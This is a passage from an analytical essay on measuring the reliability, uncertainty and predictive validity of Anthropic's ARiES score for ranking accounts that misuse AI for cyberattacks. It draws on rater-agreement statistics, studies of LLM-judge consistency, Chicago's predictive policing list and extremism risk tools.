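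The remaining option is to show the parts without a total. An investigator who sees "Threat 5, Vulnerability 33, Impact 20" learns much more than one who sees "58". This kind of profile is the best format for a file that a person will read anyway, but it cannot rank hundreds of files. One actor clearly ranks above another only if they score at least as high on every part and higher on at least one. If the three parts were independent and ties were rare, this rule would order only a quarter of all pairs, and the order of the rest would depend on how the designers traded off one part against another.

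## Measuring how uncertain a score is

An actor with a danger score of 47 might have scored 42 if another investigator had read the file, and 55 if the designers had given more points for intent. Anthropic publishes its ARiES figures without a margin of error for either source of uncertainty. A provider can estimate how much scores depend on the investigator by having a second one rate some of the cases, and how much they depend on the design by recalculating every score under different scoring rules.

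### Rating the same case twice

In a double-rating test, two investigators score the same cases, perhaps 50 of them, without seeing each other's results. If the root-mean-square difference between their totals is 7.1 points, the standard error of a single rating is 7.1/√2, or about 5 points, because both ratings contribute error to the difference. Both investigators should start from the raw logs. If they work from the same summary, its omissions and exaggerations affect both ratings, and the calculated standard error is too small.

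Ratings in categories, such as low, medium and high skill, need a correction for lucky agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated the severity of harm in 100 counseling dialogues, and two experts judged whether each dialogue was harmful. The model's verdicts matched the experts' in 78% to 87% of cases. But Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

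was only 0.33 to 0.39. If two raters each answer "harmful" 85% of the time, they will agree on about 75% of cases without reading any of them. Banned accounts pose the same problem, because nearly all of them did something wrong.

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between low and high as no worse than one between low and medium. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two steps costs four times as much as a gap of one. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, supply a good example. Two cybersecurity researchers checked 147 ATT&CK techniques that the team had assigned to behavior described in threat reports:

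| | Other researcher: supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher: supported | 113 | 3 | 3 |
| Partially supported | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Unsupported | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The researchers agreed on 132 of the 147 items, or 90%. Given how often each researcher used each label, chance alone would produce 67% agreement, so plain kappa is 0.69. Weighted kappa here counts a two-step disagreement four times as much as a one-step disagreement. There were nine one-step and six two-step disagreements, for a total of 9 + 6 × 4 = 33. Chance would produce a total of about 98.8, so weighted kappa is 1 − 33/98.8 = 0.67, as Das and colleagues report.

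The weights can also make raters seem to agree more than they do. The same researchers judged 677 relationships between items in the reports, such as a group using a tool, with a weighted kappa of 0.62. Plain kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.34. One researcher chose "partially supported" 76 times and the other 84 times, but they chose it for the same relationship only 13 times. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), which compared a model's ratings of code review comments with people's, also found much higher values with the weights than without them. A provider should publish the whole table of counts so that readers can calculate both kappas.

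For scores in points, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The standard error follows from it:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − ICC).

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single grade and 0.937 for the average of five. If ARiES scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and came from an equally reliable grader, a single score would have a standard error of 7.5 points, and an average of five would have a standard error of 3.4. The sample was small, so the ICC estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the single-grade ICC ran from 0.59 to 0.87, which corresponds to standard errors from 9.6 down to 5.4 points.

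The ICC also depends on which cases go into the test. A mix of obvious beginners and spies will produce a high ICC even if the grader is very bad at telling mid-level actors apart. A standard error in points, measured on cases near a cut-off, is harder to inflate.

### How consistently language models grade

Claude grades technical sophistication in ARiES, but Guru and colleagues report no figures on how consistent its grades are. The closest evidence from Anthropic is *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), in which Claude rated the expertise of ordinary Claude Code users on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could be anything over 50%. It also warns that such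 ratings are hard to validate, because people may not be able to label long, complicated sessions reliably enough to provide a standard for comparison. Transcripts from someone who attacked networks for weeks are probably no easier to label.

A model can judge the same case differently each time it is run. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models each judged the same chatbot answers three times. Agreement between a model's own runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two ratings per case. Even the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Averaging repeated runs reduces this kind of error, though *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found little further gain after about 20 runs.

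Averaging does not correct a grader that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, and that seems to be the larger problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models, including six versions of Claude, grade 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The average grades of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, yet all 12 models' grades correlated about equally well with the human grades (0.47 to 0.56). On a set of English essays, the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas two trained people differed by about 1%. Grades can also shift when a model is updated, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

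Sunkavalli also splits the variance into its sources, which makes it possible to calculate a standard error for different situations:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Harshness of the model | 4,048 |
| Model's harshness on particular essay topics | 245 |
| Model's disagreement with others about particular essays | 3,471 |
| Repeated runs of the same model | 1,877 |

If the only concern is whether the same model would repeat its grade, the standard error is √1,877, or 43 points. If the provider might equally well have used one of several other models, all four sources count, and the standard error is √9,641, or 98 points. On a 100-point scale, those would be 4.3 and 9.8 points. Averaging three runs reduces the larger error only from 9.8 to 9.2 points. A provider that reported only the repeat error would make its score look more than twice as precise as it is.

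Calibration helps somewhat more. Sunkavalli adjusted each model's grades using 100 essays that people had graded, and the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. The adjustment removed each model's average offset but did not correct its unusual grades for individual essays.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to give CVSS scores to software flaws described in 240 reports from outside researchers. With the best instructions, a model chose the agreed severity band for just under half of the reports, only ten percentage points better than always answering "medium". Most of the errors were too high. When given an example to follow, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. The two most accurate models dated from 2024, but a more recent frontier model made a similar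 mistake in a case study. Given a report that a user's email address could be changed without a password, it inferred an account takeover that the report had not claimed.

Feng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the models treating possible damage as demonstrated and assuming the worst when information was missing. They point out that one plausible route to harm is enough to support a high score, while a low score requires evidence that no worse route exists. ARiES counts "potential" consequences under Impact, so a model that helped to assess them could overestimate them in the same way. Two models also made arithmetic errors, answering 9.8 when their own ratings implied 10.0. A provider can prevent such errors by having an ordinary program add up the points.

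Models can also agree with one another without using a scale sensibly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models answer ten questions about how hateful various social media comments were. They analyzed the answers with a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one are

hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the rater − threshold for that answer.

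The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.92), but they were much less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. On those three questions, the thresholds did not rise steadily with each answer, so a higher answer did not reliably mean more of the quality being measured. The models' alpha on the violence question was still 0.76. If Claude's skill grades had the same defect, Claude could rank most actors correctly even though the points for "expert" and "advanced" meant little.

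Raters can agree more closely when the rubric is concrete. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) broke the safety of a chatbot's behavior into 30 specific items. Trained clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations and agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77. A model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' consensus at an alpha of 0.81. The task was narrower than judging a hacker's skill, and the clinicians worked for the company that developed the rubric. But "Did the chatbot ask a direct question about suicidal thoughts?" is the right kind of item. An equivalent for sophistication might be "Did the user correct an error in the exploit code before Claude noticed it?"

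A provider can also grade each aspect of sophistication in a separate request, so that a good impression of one affects the scores for the others less. In Sunkavalli's tests on essays, this roughly halved the effect for the cheaper models.

### How consistently reports become ATT&CK codes

Findings such as the link between lateral movement and high ARiES scores also depend on how reliably Anthropic matched its case summaries to ATT&CK techniques. People do this kind of matching fairly consistently. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, and *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports 0.76 for deciding whether a technique appears in a sentence. In the study by Das and colleagues, the researchers had the easier job of only checking 147 techniques that someone else had chosen from a catalog of almost 700,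 but they still changed or dropped 34 of them.

In the same study, four models that ran on a single graphics card also checked the techniques. Their weighted kappas against the agreed answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, so the best model did at least as well as a second person. Finding the techniques from scratch is harder. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models were given 45 reports of how malicious programs behaved in an isolated test system. They scored 0.71 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed techniques and false ones. The models had good knowledge of the catalog but misjudged whether a report contained enough evidence. All three missed masquerading, in which malware is disguised as something legitimate, even though it was labeled in 21 reports.

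*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs* cites an earlier study in which about a third of models' errors were mix-ups between techniques under the same tactic. Such errors would hardly affect a count of tactics, but false positives for rare techniques would matter more. If the coding wrongly added lateral movement to 2% of the actors who had not used it, about 16 of the 54 actors in Anthropic's lateral-movement group, nearly a third, would not belong there. If the mistakes were random, they would probably make the group look less dangerous than the real users of the technique, so the true gap in scores could be larger than the ten points reported.

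### Near a cut-off

An actor's true score is the average of all the ratings the actor could have received under the same rules, though even that average can be wrong about how dangerous the actor is. Suppose the line between low and medium risk is at 50, and rating errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 5 points. An actor whose true score is 47 is 0.6 standard errors below the line and will be rated 50 or above about 27% of the time.

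Averaging two independent ratings lowers the standard error to 3.5 points and the chance of a wrong tier to 20%. But if the grader scores everyone three points too high, the chance is 50%, and repeating the ratings will not lower it.

If ARiES scores have a standard deviation of 15 points around their average of 46.8 and a standard error of 5, about 11% of the 832 actors, or roughly 90, would be in the wrong group (below 50, or 50 and above). That standard error is fairly optimistic, because it requires an ICC of 0.89. In the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, 43% of repeated ratings changed severity band, although the researchers had chosen contentious cases.

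The order of two actors in the queue is less certain than whether one actor is above a fixed threshold, because both actors' scores contain error. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. An actor whose true score is 4 points higher than another's will receive the lower score in about 29% of ratings.

### Treating the design as uncertain

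Rating error would be the whole problem if everyone accepted the scoring rules. But the designers could reasonably have chosen other weights, another way of combining the parts, or another rule for missing facts. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed a way to test country rankings for this kind of uncertainty. It can be adapted to danger scores as follows:

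1. List every choice that a reasonable designer might have made differently, with the options for each.
2. Give each option a probability, and give each rating an error of the size found by double rating.
3. Draw one option for each choice at random and apply it to all actors. Draw a separate error for each rating.
4. Recalculate all the scores and ranks.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains, say, 90% of each actor's ranks.

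An entry in the queue might then read "rank 40, range 22 to 95". An investigator could see that the actor belongs near the top, but that there is no strong reason to review them before the actor ranked 50.

For step 2, a provider should not rely only on Claude's stated confidence in its ratings. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) collected estimates of how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks, both from nine experts and from language models simulating experts. The simulated experts' estimates showed less uncertainty than the human experts' did, particularly for more capable AI. Murray and colleagues combined the estimates using random draws much like those above and published the resulting distributions, but advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

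Uncertainty analysis shows how much the scores vary, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices are responsible. Let Y be the result, such as one actor's score, and X one of the choices. The first-order index is

S = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y),

where E is an average and V a variance. To calculate it, an analyst fixes X at each option in turn, averages Y over all the other choices, and measures how much those averages vary. S is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone settled on one option for X. The total index is

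T = E(V(Y | all choices except X)) / V(Y),

the share that would remain, on average, if everyone settled every choice except X. T is larger than S when the effect of one choice depends on another.

The three invented actors who tied at 58 points make a small example. A is the novice with the accidental worm, B is the malware author with almost no sign of impact, and C is the moderately skilled thief. Assume three open choices, with every option equally likely:

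- The weights are either equal or give half the total to one of the three parts (four options).
- The parts are combined by an ordinary average or a geometric mean.
- B's Impact, which nobody really knows, gets either 3 points or the middle value of 15.

That makes 16 combinations, few enough to calculate them all instead of sampling at random. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and do not include rating error.

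| Actor | Range of scores | Times first | Times second | Times third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34–67 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 28–73 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 58–59 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Each actor can come first or last. C's score barely changes because its three parts are similar, but its rank is no more certain than the others' because A's and B's scores can both rise above it or fall below it. A provider that published only a range of scores would make C's place in the queue look far more certain than it is.

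For B's score, the indices are:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Points for unknown Impact | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Weights | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary average or geometric mean | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The rule for missing information matters most. B comes first in all eight combinations that give him 15 points for Impact, but in only one of the eight that give him 3. Finding out whether his malware had victims would do more to settle his rank than a long review of the weights.

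The first-order indices add up to 0.90, and the remaining tenth of the variance comes from interactions between choices. For example, if B gets 3 points for Impact, switching to the geometric mean lowers his score by 14 to 16 points, because a geometric mean drops sharply when one value is very low. If he gets 15 points for Impact, the switch lowers his score by less than 2.

These figures depend on the options in the test. If the alternative to 3 points had been 6, missing information would have mattered much less. The indices also differ between actors. The rule about B's Impact has no effect on A's score. The weights account for about 56% of the variance in A's score, and the method of combining accounts for most of the rest. For a list of 832 actors, a provider could calculate a single set of indices by using the average change in rank as the result.

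### Anthropic's removal test

Guru and colleagues ran one sensitivity test, in which they removed technical sophistication from ARiES and ranked the actors again. The old and new rankings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.96, and the top six actors kept their order.

A correlation of 0.96 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but the two rankings share most of their content. Suppose a score is the sum of twelve independent parts that all vary equally. The full score then has 12 units of variance, the score without one part has 11, and they share 11. Their correlation is

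11 / √(12 × 11) = √(11/12) ≈ 0.96.

Removing one of twelve equally influential parts is enough to give Anthropic's result. The ARiES description names eight indicators, and if they were equally influential, removing one would give √(7/8), or about 0.94. Almost any single indicator in a score like this would therefore pass the test.

The same figures lie behind the earlier estimate that the sophistication points have about a third of the spread of the other points combined. Let k be the ratio of the two standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of points. The correlation between the scores with and without sophistication is then

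(1 + rk) / √(1 + k² + 2rk).

With the reported r of 0.28, a result of 0.96 gives a k of 0.33. This k is approximate because 0.96 is a rank correlation, while 0.28 appears to be an ordinary correlation of scores. Converting the rank correlation to an ordinary one, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves, lowers k only to 0.31.

Errors in Claude's sophistication grade therefore have a limited effect on the total. If ARiES scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of the sophistication points is about 4.4. With an ICC of 0.75, random errors in that grade would be about 2.2 points, which is tolerable in most of the range. This is useful evidence for Anthropic because language models can be unreliable graders. The test also supports the researchers' view that the sophistication grade does not produce the highest scores. However, the top-ranked actor, GTG-1002,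 was a poor test case because it has a perfect score, so no other actor can overtake it when the designers remove an indicator.

The test does not show that the sophistication grade measures sophistication. If Claude had assigned those points at random, with the same spread, removing them would have given a correlation of about 0.95. The test also does not show that the remaining points are right. Claude's grade and the other indicators draw on the same account activity, so a misleading transcript could raise several of them at once, and removing any one of them would leave the ranking much the same.

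Agreement across the whole list can also hide changes in the middle. If the line between low and medium risk divided the actors in half both before and after the removal, a correlation of 0.96 would still mean that more than 70 of the 832 changed sides. Anthropic has both sets of scores, so it could count them exactly. It could also repeat the test for each of the other indicators, then vary the weights and the rule for missing information at the same time. The total index is designed to detect choices that matter only in combination, which removing one indicator while leaving everything else fixed cannot reveal.

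## Testing the score against what users go on to do

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that it ought to predict. A danger score could have a small margin of error, change little under every reasonable change to its design, and still be useless for predicting who will cause harm. If users with high ARiES scores were no more likely than those with low scores to attack anyone, investigators would have little reason to read their files first. ARiES isn't meant to predict whether an attack will succeed, because that also depends on the victim's defenses.

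### Choosing the outcome and the period

For a queue of hacking cases, the outcome could be an attempt to break into someone else's system within 90 days of the rating. Attempts are a better measure than successes, which also depend on whether someone intervenes. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, criticize a study that compared extremists who completed their attacks with those whose attacks were stopped. A difference between those groups may reflect good police work rather than anything about the extremists.

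The right period depends on the use. A decision about calling the police concerns the next few days or weeks. A test of the queue needs a longer period because an intruder can stay hidden in a network for months, but over a year or two people also get better models and change their plans. The provider should write down the outcome and the period before looking at any results, because with enough outcomes to pick from, one will probably fit the score by chance.

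### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates the people who go on to attack from the people who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-attacker. Suppose three actors with scores of 80, 60 and 45 later attack someone, and four with scores of 70, 50, 40 and 30 do not. The table shows whether the attacker's score is higher or lower in each pair:

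| | Non-attacker with 70 | Non-attacker with 50 | Non-attacker with 40 | Non-attacker with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with 80 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Attacker with 60 | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Attacker with 45 | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The attacker has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5 and perfect ones would give 1.

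Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. ARiES scores don't come with probabilities, but a provider could attach some and check them, as in this invented example:

| Score | Stated chance of an attack | Actors | Attackers expected | Attackers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 2% | 500 | 10 | 5 |
| 50–74 | 10% | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 75–100 | 40% | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The three groups are in the right order, which is enough for a queue. But every stated chance is twice the observed one, and that could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to call the police. Researchers who study violence look at both the order (discrimination) and the accuracy of the stated chances (calibration). Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), for example, reviewed both for 40 machine-learning models that predict violent behavior.

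### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a provider bans an actor, it usually can no longer observe the outcome that the score was meant to predict. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues use the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. The behavior of released defendants is therefore a poor guide to what the jailed ones would have done.

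Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. To adapt it to bans, a provider could randomly assign 2,000 borderline accounts to two reviewers, 1,000 each. If the strict reviewer leaves 200 accounts open and the lenient one leaves 400, the provider then sets aside the 200 of the lenient reviewer's open accounts with the highest danger scores, as if it had banned them too. If the remaining 200 do less harm than the strict reviewer's 200, the score has picked out dangerous users better than the strict reviewer did.

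This works only for cases on which reviewers differ. Every reviewer would have banned GTG-1002, so there are no comparable accounts that stayed open. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail under selective labels. Many of them give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, and here there may be none. The paper suggests that a model can learn from the experts' verdicts where their consistency reflects real expertise. That may be a sensible way to train a model, but testing a danger score against those verdicts would show only whether it agrees with the investigators. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still treats selective labels as the core problem in such evaluations, though he welcomes new methods that Ben-Michael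 and colleagues have tried in criminal justice.

Banning a hacker doesn't prevent further attacks the way jailing a defendant prevents a missed court date, because the hacker can switch to another company's model. Even when there is a victim, the provider may never find out. Hacked companies often keep break-ins quiet, and those that report them rarely know which AI account the attacker used. The missing cases are unlikely to be random, because the people who are best at evading detection are the least likely to turn up in an incident report. ARiES gives points for attempts to evade detection, and a test based on such reports could make that indicator look worthless even if it identifies some of the most dangerous actors.

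Finally, all 832 accounts in Anthropic's data broke the company's rules on cyber activity, so the data cannot show whether ARiES separates dangerous users from harmless ones. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues describe a study of extremism with the same problem. Its database contained only attackers, so the researchers could calculate how well a tool told bombers from other attackers, but not how well it told attackers from everyone else.

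### Chicago's list of likely victims and shooters

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. The first version of the model behind the list used only two facts about each person. One was how many homicide victims the police had arrested together with that person. The other was how many such links the person had indirectly, through a shared co-arrestee. Staff then adjusted the list by hand.

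Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the RAND Corporation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They could not run an experiment because the department refused to choose people at random, so they compared the listed people with 17,754 others who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this comparison group to resemble the listed people in age, arrests and other respects, and followed both groups for a year.

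Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. That is 0.7% of the listed people, compared with 0.4% of the larger group of 17,754. The gap could easily be due to chance. If the listed people had faced the same risk as the larger group, one or two deaths would have been typical, and three or more would have happened about one time in five.

After the adjustments, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of becoming a victim. But the police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting. This was the only significant difference among five outcomes, and it was based on nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the arrests as proof that the list was accurate,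 because they were partly an effect of the list. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it searched for victims of its high scorers and then reported that high scorers had more victims.

Saunders and colleagues tested how police used the list, not how accurate the model was, and police made little use of it. Commanders got almost no guidance, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed. The list also did not distinguish people likely to shoot someone from people likely to get shot, who presumably need different visits from the police. A danger score can also fail to separate offenders from victims, since an account that criminals have hijacked belongs to one of their victims.

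The model's developers reported much better results for a later version, with 29% of the top 400 people becoming involved in gun violence within 18 months. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its study of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. The department left everyone's scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, and it shut the program down in November 2019.

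AI providers change their products faster than Chicago changed its model, so a year-long test could easily be out of date before it ends. A provider can keep calculating the old version of the score in the background after a new one replaces it, so that the test can finish and the provider can compare the two versions on the same people.

### Tools for assessing extremists

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found 20 studies of six tools for judging whether a person will commit extremist violence. In every study that compared ratings with violence, the outcome was already known when the raters assessed the person.

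The best-studied tool, TRAP-18, is a checklist of 18 warning signs. Across four studies with 238 people in total, the correlation between TRAP-18 scores and violence was 0.62, though the individual studies' correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The overall correlation is much higher than those for the HCR-20 and the VRAG, two established tools for assessing the risk of violence, which are about 0.40 and 0.48. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues suspect that biased samples or overfitting inflated the TRAP-18 result.

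The highest came from a study of 44 people, two of whom had committed extremist violence. Both scored higher than the other 42. Chance alone would produce that result only about once in 950 tries, so hindsight is a likelier problem than the small sample. A rater who knows that someone carried out an attack may see warning signs in behavior that would otherwise look ordinary.

Missing information distorted the scores as well. In a study that relied on public sources, raters lacked the information to score half of the 18 items in the average case. Everyone in the study had taken part in an attack or belonged to a terrorist group, but European cases had more gaps and fewer recorded warning signs than American ones, so the tool recommended fewer Europeans for active monitoring. A danger score that gives no points for unknown facts would also underrate poorly documented actors.

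Results from a research team may not hold up in daily use. Two experienced researchers who applied a British tool, the ERG22+, to 50 cases agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.93. When 33 trained practitioners rated two cases, agreement was lower, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.59. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues, who reviewed research up to the end of 2021, conclude that such tools are useful checklists but should not be the only basis for important security decisions.

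The police know who their subjects are and nearly always learn of a killing, while an AI provider may have only an email address and never hear about a theft. But the provider has a word-for-word record of the actor's requests, whereas Chicago relied on arrest records and most of the extremism studies relied on public sources such as news articles. Attempted break-ins are also presumably far more common among people banned for hacking than homicides are among people with arrest records, which makes a test easier. Because of these differences, the accuracy figures from Chicago and TRAP-18 are weak evidence of how accurate ARiES is, but a provider could still make all the same design mistakes.

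### Tests that a provider could run

The best protection against hindsight is to rate each case, lock the rating and wait. A provider that doesn't want to wait can use old cases if it cuts each file off at a fixed point, such as the day a classifier first flagged the account. The raters should not know what happened later. That is harder to ensure when the rater is a language model, because one trained after November 2025 may recognize the GTG-1002 campaign from news reports.

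The sample should include banned accounts at every score level, accounts that reviewers flagged and then cleared, and accounts of confirmed security researchers. The researchers are the hardest test because their jobs involve asking for attack code. If they and criminals both averaged 55 points, ARiES would be measuring how technical a conversation is.

Investigators can then rank the cases from the raw logs without seeing the scores. This gives results within weeks but, like the committee's test of CVSS, shows only whether the scores agree with experts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not make people better at forecasting the results of research studies, and that confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. These findings may not apply to predicting what hackers will do, so a provider should have its investigators write down their own forecasts and check those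 as well.

To find out what users went on to do, the provider can search incident reports from security companies and governments for details that appear in its logs, such as victims' names, server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Whoever does the search should not know the scores and should spend as much time on low scorers as on high scorers. Otherwise the provider may link more high scorers to incidents simply because it looked harder at them, which was the problem with Chicago's arrests.

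How precise the result is depends mostly on how many attackers the search finds. With 30 attackers and 300 other users, an AUC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. With only 10 attackers, the interval would be about 0.57 to 0.93, which ranges from nearly useless to excellent. Adding thousands more harmless users would hardly narrow the interval.

Some evidence comes from outside the provider. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected from attackers' machines, where programs such as Claude Code and Cursor had left them. Some of the users were writing malware and others were scaling up criminal campaigns, but many were looking for software flaws, some of them for bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

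If Talos shared such logs with the providers, they could look up the matching accounts and score them from their own records. Because the logs did not reach Talos through a provider's classifiers, they might offer a rare chance to find dangerous users whom the provider had never flagged. The logs would also show what an actor did outside the provider's service. In one case, an actor gave up on a model that refused a task and got an uncensored model to do it. The sample is biased, though, because it includes only people careless enough to leave their logs where Talos could get them.

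Biasini reports that an actor's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Novices made malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and could not improve them, while experts got sophisticated tools. Guru and colleagues took the weak correlations in their ARiES results as a sign that skill is a poor guide to uplift. They could both be right, because a novice may gain a lot and still end up with a poor tool. But if ARiES is meant to find the people who will do the most damage, Biasini's Talos cases are a reason to give skill more influence, though not a strong one, because they are selected examples without published counts.

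### Estimating the harm directly

A provider could also skip the points and estimate the expected harm. Murray and colleagues did this for nine types of cyberattack, using the formula

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

They broke down the chance of success by the ATT&CK tactics the attack requires. They then estimated each factor twice, once without AI and once for attackers whose AI can solve problems of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.

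Modest increases in several factors of this formula can add up to a large increase in total damage. Suppose 100 actors each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million. If AI raises those figures to 120 actors, 25 attempts, 6% and $220,000, the total is $39.6 million, although no factor has risen by more than a quarter. In the real models, AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

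The nine human experts assessed only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts were used at a larger scale, and a human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of how much AI adds to quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often much lower. A provider that used simulated experts to rate its users might therefore underestimate the worst cases.

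The models describe types of attack, not individuals. To rate one person, an investigator would drop the number of actors and estimate the other three factors. The result would be in dollars, which makes it easier to prove wrong than a score of 58 points. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If real losses don't change, its designers know the model needs fixing. But they also concede that such models are hard to validate because there are few data on harm linked to AI. Expected-harm models therefore lack the same outcome data as ARiES.

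Experts might do better to estimate the expected damage directly from a description of the AI system, rather than estimating the parts. They could then allow for effects that the formula leaves out because it treats its factors as independent. For example, an attack that pays well will attract more criminals, and companies that lose enough money will improve their defenses.

The argument for estimating each factor separately is that narrow questions are easier to think about and readers can see exactly which number they dispute. But agreement on the factors may be misleading. If experts agree on every factor and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, which its designers chose without them.

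There is some evidence that details can distract forecasters. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports experiments in which people predicted the winners of games. Those who first thought about details of the game gave less weight to information useful for picking the winner. But the participants made the final prediction themselves, whereas Murray and colleagues leave that step to a formula, so the results may not apply to their method.

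A provider could run its own comparison by asking a panel how many of 200 newly banned actors will appear in incident reports within 90 days. Half of the panel, chosen at random, would answer directly. The other half would estimate how many of the actors will attack someone, what share of those attacks the victims will notice and report, and what share of those reports investigators will trace to an account. Multiplying the three estimates gives a second forecast of the same number. One round would prove little, but by repeating the exercise every quarter, the provider would learn within a few years which method works better for its own cases.

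## Setting tiers, acting on them and comparing them over time

Anthropic sorts ARiES scores into low, medium, high and critical tiers but attaches no action to any of them. That does little harm while the tiers only describe accounts it has already banned. A provider that bans people or calls the police because of a tier needs a reason for where it sets the cut-off.

### A cut-off from the costs of two mistakes

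Decision theory supplies one. A provider can act against a harmless user (a false alarm) or leave a dangerous one alone (a miss). Call the costs of these mistakes C_FP and C_FN, for false positive and false negative, and let p be the probability that the user is dangerous. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because it is a mistake only if the user is harmless. Doing nothing costs p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

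p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should act whenever the chance of danger is above 10%.

C_FN should include only the harm that the action would have prevented, since a banned hacker can move to another company's model. The cut-off therefore differs from one action to the next. These invented figures are for a suspected hacker who, if dangerous, will do $100,000 of damage:

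| Action | Cost if the user is harmless | Damage prevented if the user is dangerous | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an investigator read the file | $100 | $40,000 | 0.25% |
| Ban the account | $5,000 | $45,000 | 10% |
| Refer the user to the police | $50,000 | $75,000 | 40% |

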